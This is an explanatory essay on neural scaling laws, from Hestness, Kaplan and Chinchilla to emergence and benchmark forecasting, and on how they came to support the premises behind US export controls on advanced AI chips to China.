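# Scaling laws as a reason to restrict access to advanced AI chips

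## The argument and the terms it uses

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. As computation increases, the model's error falls by an amount that researchers can forecast. From about 2020, analysts and officials in the United States concluded from this that if better AI requires more computation, and computation on the largest scale requires chips that only a handful of companies can make, then a government can hold back a rival country's AI by withholding those chips. This reasoning is one of the main grounds for the restrictions that the United States has placed on sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

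### What a training run costs

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The parameters start with random values. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a passage, calculates how to change each parameter to make that token more probable, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

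The error that shrinks along the way is called the loss. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one tenth, the loss would be 2.30. Researchers also call this number cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and a scaling law for language models is usually a formula that predicts it. Capability, meaning what a model can do for someone who gives it a task, is less precisely defined, and its connection with loss needs separate evidence.

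In AI, "compute" means computing power, or the total number of arithmetic operations a task takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second.

For a standard language model the total follows from two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked it out by counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, the calculation of how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, so another 4. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the training compute *C* is therefore

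*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token (6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰). One set of estimates in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives this pairing as the best use of that much compute.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this part because it was small for the models they studied. If a developer trains on the same text several times, the formula counts its tokens each time, as in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token. For these models, *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, counts only the active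 parameters.

The time a computation takes on one chip is its total FLOP divided by the chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data, and Epoch AI puts typical use in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, a single H100 would finish the small example in three and a half days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly the scale of the frontier (the most capable models at a given date), would occupy about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

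### Where the compute goes

Developers spend compute on a model at three points. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the things a model learns at this stage, and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

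Inference is the use of a finished model. Each token that a model reads or writes requires only the forward calculation, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run. Total inference compute can still be large, because millions of people may use the same model and a single hard task may require many tokens. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went to inference. The balance differs between firms. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

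"Research and training" covers more than the run that produces a released model. Developers also pay for trial runs, artificial training data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. A shortage of chips can therefore hurt a developer in several ways besides shrinking the final run.

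### Chips and the firms that make them

Training and running an AI model consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time, whereas an AI chip has many small arithmetic units that do these multiplications simultaneously. The units sit idle unless numbers reach them fast enough, so chip makers put stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right next to the processor. Developers connect thousands of these chips with fast network links in a data centre because no single chip could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

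The amount of computation a chip does per dollar of its price changes quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares two leading Nvidia chips. The H100 cost $34,000 on release in 2022, six times as much as the P100 of 2016, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. To add up fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

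Better chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an analysis that attributes about 40 per cent of that growth to larger numbers of chips, 33 per cent to longer training runs and 27 per cent to better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 chips, and reportedly used 25,000 of a newer type for GPT-4, released three years later.

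Only a few companies supply this hardware, and some steps depend on a single company. The American firm Nvidia designs the chips that made up over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. Most of the designers own no factories, and nearly all of them have their chips made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, chiefly in Taiwan. The exception is Huawei, which has used a separate manufacturing chain since American controls restricted its access to TSMC. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.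 Their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 were about 50, 33 and 18 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). New suppliers cannot easily enter these markets. ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop, as Sastry and colleagues note.

Many firms that train models own few chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer can also rent chips that stay in a data centre in another country. This is called remote access, and a rule that covers only hardware shipments does not stop it.

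### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get the government's permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The government can grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for commercial goods that also have military uses. American rules can also apply to a chip made in Taiwan if its production relies on American technology.

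BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They covered the chips and, to keep Chinese firms from building their own, the equipment and software for making advanced chips. BIS has changed the rules repeatedly since. Sastry and colleagues say such controls are generally meant to slow a rival's technological progress, above all in military capabilities, by denying it the most advanced compute.

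### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from scaling laws to chip controls has five steps.

1. **Capability rises predictably with compute.** A developer who spends more compute on training gets a better model, and can estimate beforehand how much better.
2. **Frontier amounts of compute need advanced chips in large numbers.** Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but the numbers become unwieldy. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed, so the run that would occupy 29,000 H100s for a hundred days would need some 230,000 V100s, with the electricity and the network links to match.
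3. **Few firms make these chips, so a government can deny access to them.** Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can use to the full at a time, and whoever holds it can shut others out.
4. **Older, domestic, smuggled or rented chips do not make up the loss.** The comparison moves with time. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a country that has to live on its existing stock holds a shrinking share of the total.
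5. **Less compute therefore means weaker models, or the same models later.** With 2,900 H100s instead of 29,000, a developer could train a model with a tenth of the compute in the same hundred days, or could carry out the full run in a thousand.

Any one of these can fail even if the others hold. Scaling laws might hold exactly, yet the controls could achieve nothing because smugglers and foreign data centres supply the compute they were meant to restrict. The controls might severely cut a country's compute, but its models might not fall far behind if its developers use compute more efficiently. The controls could also hamper a country even if pretraining stopped yielding better models, because a shortage of chips would still make it harder to serve users or run experiments.

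The first premise does not establish the conclusion on its own. A scaling law describes what happens when developers add compute to a given method, not who can buy chips. It also doesn't determine which of two developers will have the better model if they use different methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements that reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers calculate effective compute by multiplying actual compute by the gain from these improvements since a reference date. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute and methods ten times as efficient has the same effective compute as the rival. It may have developed those methods itself or read about them in a published paper. It can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and so benefit from compute that somebody else paid for.

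Disputes about chip controls often conflate three questions. One is whether scaling laws hold, which concerns the first premise and is tested by training experiments. Another is whether the controls reduced China's computing power, which concerns the second, third and fourth premises. To answer it, analysts count the chips sold, made, smuggled and rented, and from these counts calculate a compute gap, the ratio of the compute available to American firms to that available to Chinese firms. The last is whether less compute led to less capable models, which concerns the fifth premise. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time by which one country's best models trail the other's on the same test. A large compute gap can occur alongside a short capability lag, and explaining why requires knowledge of methods, distillation and the uses of compute as well as chip counts.

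## 2017–2022: measuring how performance grows with compute

The first premise, that capability rises predictably with compute, grew out of an earlier finding about data. In 2017 researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu wanted to know how much accuracy a developer gains by collecting more training examples. Statistical theory predicted a power law, a relationship of the form

error = *k* × *m*^(−β)

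where *m* is the number of training examples, *k* is a constant and β is the exponent. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in *m* multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−β), whether the developer starts with a thousand examples or a billion. On a graph with logarithmic axes the relationship is a straight line, and β is its steepness. Most of the theoretical work put β at 0.5 or 1.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took a leading model for each task, shuffled its training set and divided it into portions, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion, they searched for the model size that made the fewest errors on examples kept out of training. The work took about 50 years of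 processor time. Plotted on logarithmic axes, error against training set size formed a straight line in all four areas, but the lines were much flatter than theory predicted.

| Task | Measured exponent β | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (first guess) | 0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
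| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |

Adding data improved performance more slowly in language than in the other areas, but the language results were the most regular. Two very different designs of word-prediction model had almost the same exponent. In general, a better design lowered the whole line of error against data without making it steeper. A better design therefore has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed amount at any scale. Researchers who calculate effective compute make the same kind of assumption about compute.

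The line has limits at both ends. With too few examples, a model can only guess. Hestness and colleagues also expected error to stop falling once the dataset was large enough, because some error comes from mislabelled examples or real unpredictability in the data, but they had not reached that point on any real task.

### Loss and compute

Three years later Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, extended the measurements to model size and compute. They trained models using the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, on 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The researchers varied the amount of text, the length of training and the shape of the network, and recorded the loss on text held back from training.

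They fitted one power law for each of three situations: a small model with ample data, a large model with little data, and a limited amount of compute that the developer divides in the best way between model size and training. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. The compute law is

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute and *C*₀ a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The fit held over eight orders of magnitude, meaning that the largest training runs used roughly a hundred million times as much compute as the smallest.

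Many other design choices mattered little. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss if the number of parameters stayed the same. Models trained on the web pages also improved steadily on books and Wikipedia, though their loss there was higher than on web pages by a roughly constant amount. The type of network did make a difference. The LSTM, an older type, matched the Transformer on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones.

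These results gave developers a reason to buy more compute. If the trend continued, they could predict the performance of a large training run from small ones. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained the laws, and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They also found a contradiction in their own equations. If a developer followed their advice on dividing compute, the amount of training text would grow so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point. Google's 2022 model PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times that estimate.

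### Chinchilla and the division of compute

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended putting most of any new compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, it advised, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

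In 2022 a DeepMind team tested the advice with more than 400 new training runs, which it reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The team estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- **Following training curves.** The team trained each model size for four different lengths of time. For every amount of compute, it then looked up which run had the lowest loss and noted the size of that model.
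- **Fixing the compute.** The team chose nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. Small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text, so a graph of loss against size had the shape of a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
- **Fitting a formula.** The team fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs.

In three estimates, the best model size for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 work. So parameters and training tokens should grow about equally. With ten times the compute, each should roughly triple.

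The DeepMind team attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training, and a model reaches its best loss only if the lowering finishes when the training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and recorded intermediate losses. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than it would after a short run with a schedule of matching length. The team therefore argued that the earlier work had underestimated how well models perform when trained on less text, and that this contributed to its conclusion in favor of large models. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship between compute and the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

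To test its result at full scale, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, with as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. It did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. This was a single comparison, and DeepMind had also changed the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, but the margin was wide. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was smaller.

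This led developers to adopt a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model needs less compute each time it is used.

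### What a tenth of the compute costs

The DeepMind formula makes it possible to calculate what a shortage of compute does to a model. It is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

where *N* and *D* again stand for parameters and training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite text, and together they make up the reducible loss. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

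Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute *C*, equal to 6*ND*. If it makes the model 1 per cent larger, it must use about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The model penalty falls by α per cent of its value and the text penalty rises by β per cent of its value. At the best division these changes cancel:

α*A* / *N*^α = β*B* / *D*^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion as compute grows, which requires *N*^α to grow in step with *D*^β. Because *N* times *D* is proportional to *C*, it follows that the best *N* grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)), and that both penalties shrink as

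*C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15. A developer with a tenth of the compute therefore trains a model with about 1.4 times the reducible loss (10^0.15).

This exponent is three times the 0.050 reported in 2020, but the two describe different quantities. The 2020 law applies to the whole loss and has no floor, while the newer one applies only to the part of the loss above *E*.

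The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a graph in the paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its margins of error were also far too narrow, and would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify. There were two causes. The paper had rounded the constants too much, and the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, which members of the DeepMind team confirmed. The corrected formula is

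*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

It agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and its compute exponent is about 0.18.

The table applies both versions to two developers. One trains a model like Chinchilla, and the other has a tenth of the compute and reduces parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

| | Full compute | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²² FLOP |
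| Parameters | 70 billion | 22 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 443 billion |
| Reducible loss, 2022 constants | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Total loss, 2022 constants | 1.94 | 2.04 |
| Reducible loss, corrected constants | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Total loss, corrected constants | 1.97 | 2.05 |

The correction raises the ratio of reducible losses from 1.4 to 1.5, but a tenfold shortage of compute still raises the total loss by about 0.1, or 5 per cent. With the 2022 constants, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token falls from about 14 to 13 per cent.

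Such a shallow curve can support opposite conclusions about chip controls. The developer with a tenth of the chips can still compete, because its model's predictions are only slightly worse. But to close that small gap by adding compute, it needs ten times as much as it has. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute using the corrected constants, or about 90 times using the original ones.

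A difference of 0.1 in loss can be large enough for users to notice, based on a rough comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla. The formula predicts a loss for Gopher only 0.03 to 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, depending on the constants, yet Chinchilla scored nearly eight points higher on MMLU.

The same comparison shows how much compute a better training recipe can save. By the formula, a developer that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with a quarter to a half of Gopher's compute. DeepMind achieved this gain without new chips, and anyone who read the paper could do the same. It was an early example of the algorithmic progress that later complicated the case for chip controls.

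### Where the forecasts hold

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal computer code that was not in the training data, without using any partial results from the run. It used a power law with a floor, fitted to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the final loss was almost exactly as predicted. The company did not publish the amount of compute, the size of the model or the details of its training, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

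OpenAI got this result by devoting much of the GPT-4 project to training methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale, because nobody could afford to tune the full run by trial and error. A scaling law applies to a particular network design, mixture of text and way of setting the learning rate. If any of these changes, the constants may change, and so may the exponent. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

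The constants even depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. Laboratories with different vocabularies get losses on different scales, so an analyst must convert them to a common unit, such as loss per byte of text, before comparing them. Published losses therefore don't directly show whether an American or a Chinese laboratory is ahead, and comparisons between countries rely on test scores instead.

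The experiments also covered a limited range of conditions. Almost none of the DeepMind runs repeated any text, and the formula treats every token as new, so it does not cover a developer who has run out of text and must repeat it. The DeepMind team also noticed the best model size bending away from a straight line at high compute, which would make a long extrapolation unreliable. OpenAI's forecast across a factor of 10,000 in compute shows that long extrapolations can work under careful control, but it is weaker evidence about a laboratory that changes its methods with every model, as most do.

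### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, a group led from Google, collected cases in which this seemed to happen. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

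Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved abruptly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Some techniques also helped only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem did not help models trained with less than about 10²³ FLOP.

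Experts could easily misread a model's failure on a test. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, in which the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be at fault. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much compute, and it succeeded.

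Whether such jumps are real matters a good deal for chip controls. If an ability appears only above some amount of compute, a government can deny a rival that ability altogether by keeping it below that amount. If abilities improve gradually, the rival still gets a less reliable version. Sudden jumps would also make it harder to know in advance where to set the limit.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from scoring methods that respond unevenly to steady improvement. For example, a model might have to get all five tokens of an arithmetic answer right to earn a point. If it gets each token right 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, its score is 1 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy per token the score is 8 per cent, at 80 per cent it is 33, and at 95 per cent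 it is 77. Steady gains in accuracy per token therefore look like a sudden rise in the score. A measure that gives partial credit would show the improvement from the start.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six tasks they measured loss as well as accuracy, and found that loss was improving even in small models whose accuracy was at chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which do not require long answers that could hide partial progress, and because they still could not use the smooth improvement in loss to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

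Later experiments support a position between the two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two tests, MMLU and C-Eval, to examine models at many stages of training. It measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer. Scores on all three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers and repeated the training with different random starting values. The results fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. The random starting values had helped determine which models learned to add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings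 of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not others.

If the threshold is a level of loss, a limit on compute is less exact than it seems, because a developer with better data or methods can reach that loss with fewer chips. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about their own list, which gave the amounts of compute at which particular models had first shown an ability. Models with better training data, they noted, might show it with less compute.

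### Forecasting test scores

OpenAI had tried to predict programming ability as well as loss. It used HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a model passes if its code works. For a selection of these problems, OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) fell as a power law in compute. It then forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose graph was published. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

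The selection was necessary because the method works only if small models succeed at least occasionally. If every small model fails every time, there is no trend to extend. The method is therefore least useful for predicting the abilities that governments worry about most, which are those no existing model has. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

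Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast. Loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the right answer, but the model's score also depends on how it divides the rest among the wrong ones. With four options, a model that assigns 40 per cent to the right answer is correct if the others get 20 per cent each, and wrong if one of them gets 50. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to shifts in the probabilities of the wrong answers.

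Researchers at Apple obtained better results by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, made 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and related compute directly to the scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Their formula is

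−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and *A* and α have different values for each test. It is the same form that OpenAI had used for programming. It produces an S-shaped curve, on which scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100 per cent.

Researchers fitted a formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the benchmark scores of larger runs. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The error was half a point on SciQ, a science test, and nearly six points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting loss first and then estimating the score from the loss gave worse forecasts, because the errors of the two steps added up.

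This is good evidence that scores can follow compute closely, although the conditions were favourable. All the models in the test used the same recipe, with 20 tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves only to scores at least five points above chance, so they did not try to predict when a model would first score above chance. The largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting and less than a two-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

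Other papers show how predictions can fail when these conditions aren't met. In *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the constants fitted to one model and one test do not carry over to other pairs, so an analyst can't apply a curve from one laboratory's models to another's. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists several studies in which scaling laws failed to predict test scores under realistic constraints.

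Training after pretraining further weakens the link between compute and performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that teaching a model to follow instructions or give answers people prefer can change its scores considerably with no change in pretraining compute. Models from different developers therefore scatter widely around any average trend. The study instead estimates a boundary, the performance that developers have been able to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This boundary is more useful than the average to a government trying to limit a rival, because a capable laboratory with few chips may come close to it while one with more chips falls short.

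## 2018–2022: from a research finding to a case for controlling chips

The policy argument began with estimates of how much compute developers were using, two years before Kaplan and colleagues measured how compute affected performance. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the compute used to train the best-known AI systems. Policy papers usually cite their analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, as "AI and Compute". Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold each year. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, similar to the pace at which chips improved.

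For most systems, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations directly. Where a paper gave too little detail, they multiplied the number of chips by peak speed, training time and an assumed utilisation of about a third. They used both methods for AlexNet, which was trained on two graphics chips for five and a half days. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the chip-based estimate was 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

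These figures measured how much compute developers used, not how well their systems performed. On performance, Amodei and Hernandez said only that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". They also listed important advances that had needed little compute, such as the original Transformer, which used about a twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. They recommended considering more funding for academic research and starting work on safety and misuse early. They did not discuss export controls, but noted that compute is much easier to measure than data or new ideas, which later became one of the main arguments for regulating compute.

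### What the same computation costs on older chips

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, considered what the growth in compute meant for competition between countries. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) reasoned that if leading systems need so much more computation each year, the price of computation largely determines who can build them. He started from OpenAI's figure for the growth in compute and did not cite the scaling laws published earlier that year.

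Khan then estimated how much cheaper computation is on the newest AI chips. Smaller transistors do more work for the same electricity, so over a three-year working life the newest chips are at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology. For training AI, chips with specialised designs are also 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as ordinary processors. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the newest AI chips are 100 to 10,000 times as cost-effective as ordinary processors made with old technology.

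A longer CSET report, *AI Chips* (2020), which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann, gives an example of a leading system that takes a month to train and costs $100 million. With Khan's factors, the same run would cost:

| Chips used | Cost relative to the newest AI chips | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Newest AI chips | 1 | $100 million |
| Older AI chips | at least 10 | at least $1 billion |
| Newest ordinary processors | 10 to 1,000 | $1 billion to $100 billion |
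| Older ordinary processors | 100 to 10,000 | $10 billion to $1 trillion |

Khan and Mann concluded that staying at the frontier without the newest AI chips was virtually impossible. This is the main support for the second premise, that frontier amounts of compute need advanced chips. For export controls, the relevant factor in the table is the tenfold one rather than the larger ones, because a country that loses access to new AI chips falls back on older AI chips, not on ordinary processors. Khan also counted the four newest manufacturing generations, with technology up to five years old, as state of the art, so the tenfold factor applies to a country held back by more than about five years. A factor of that size is plausible, since computation per dollar rose seventeenfold in the six years between Nvidia's P100 and H100, equivalent to a little over tenfold in five.

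By this calculation, training a model without advanced chips is more expensive but still possible. A government determined to have one such model in 2020 could have paid $1 billion instead of $100 million. A developer with a fixed budget would have got a tenth of the compute and, by the Chinchilla formula, a loss about 5 per cent higher. But because the cost is multiplied, the extra expense becomes harder to bear as training runs grow. Many governments could find an extra $900 million, but very few could pay ten times the price of a run that already costs billions.

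Khan thought the United States and its allies could keep their advantage because so few factories could make the newest AI chips. These factories had 8.5 per cent of the world's chip-making capacity, and American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled essentially all of them. American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominated the market for manufacturing equipment. Khan estimated that if these countries jointly limited China's access to the technology, China might be unable to produce such chips for a decade or more.

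Khan proposed withholding the means of making chips. His companion paper with Carrick Flynn that month was titled "Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips", and China could depend on foreign chips only if it could still buy them. The controls of October 2022 went further and withheld the best chips as well.

### The ingredient a government can withhold

In August 2020 CSET published *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020), which summarized modern AI in one sentence: machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. With this framework, officials could ask whether a government could keep each of the three inputs from a rival. Khan and Mann had already written that software, algorithms and datasets were not effective targets for controls, so attention naturally fell on hardware.

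This is a good reason to choose chips over the alternatives, but it does not show that chips are decisive. The early papers did little to show how far better algorithms or data can make up for a shortage of compute.

Ben Buchanan joined the White House in 2021. In *Ben Buchanan on AI*, an interview that Jordan Schneider recorded in late 2025, he recalled arriving with many hypotheses about AI that he believed were sound. By the time of the interview, he was arguing that a lead in compute gives the United States time but not safety. He thought the lead would disappear unless the country also built more energy capacity, enforced its rules and used AI inside the government.

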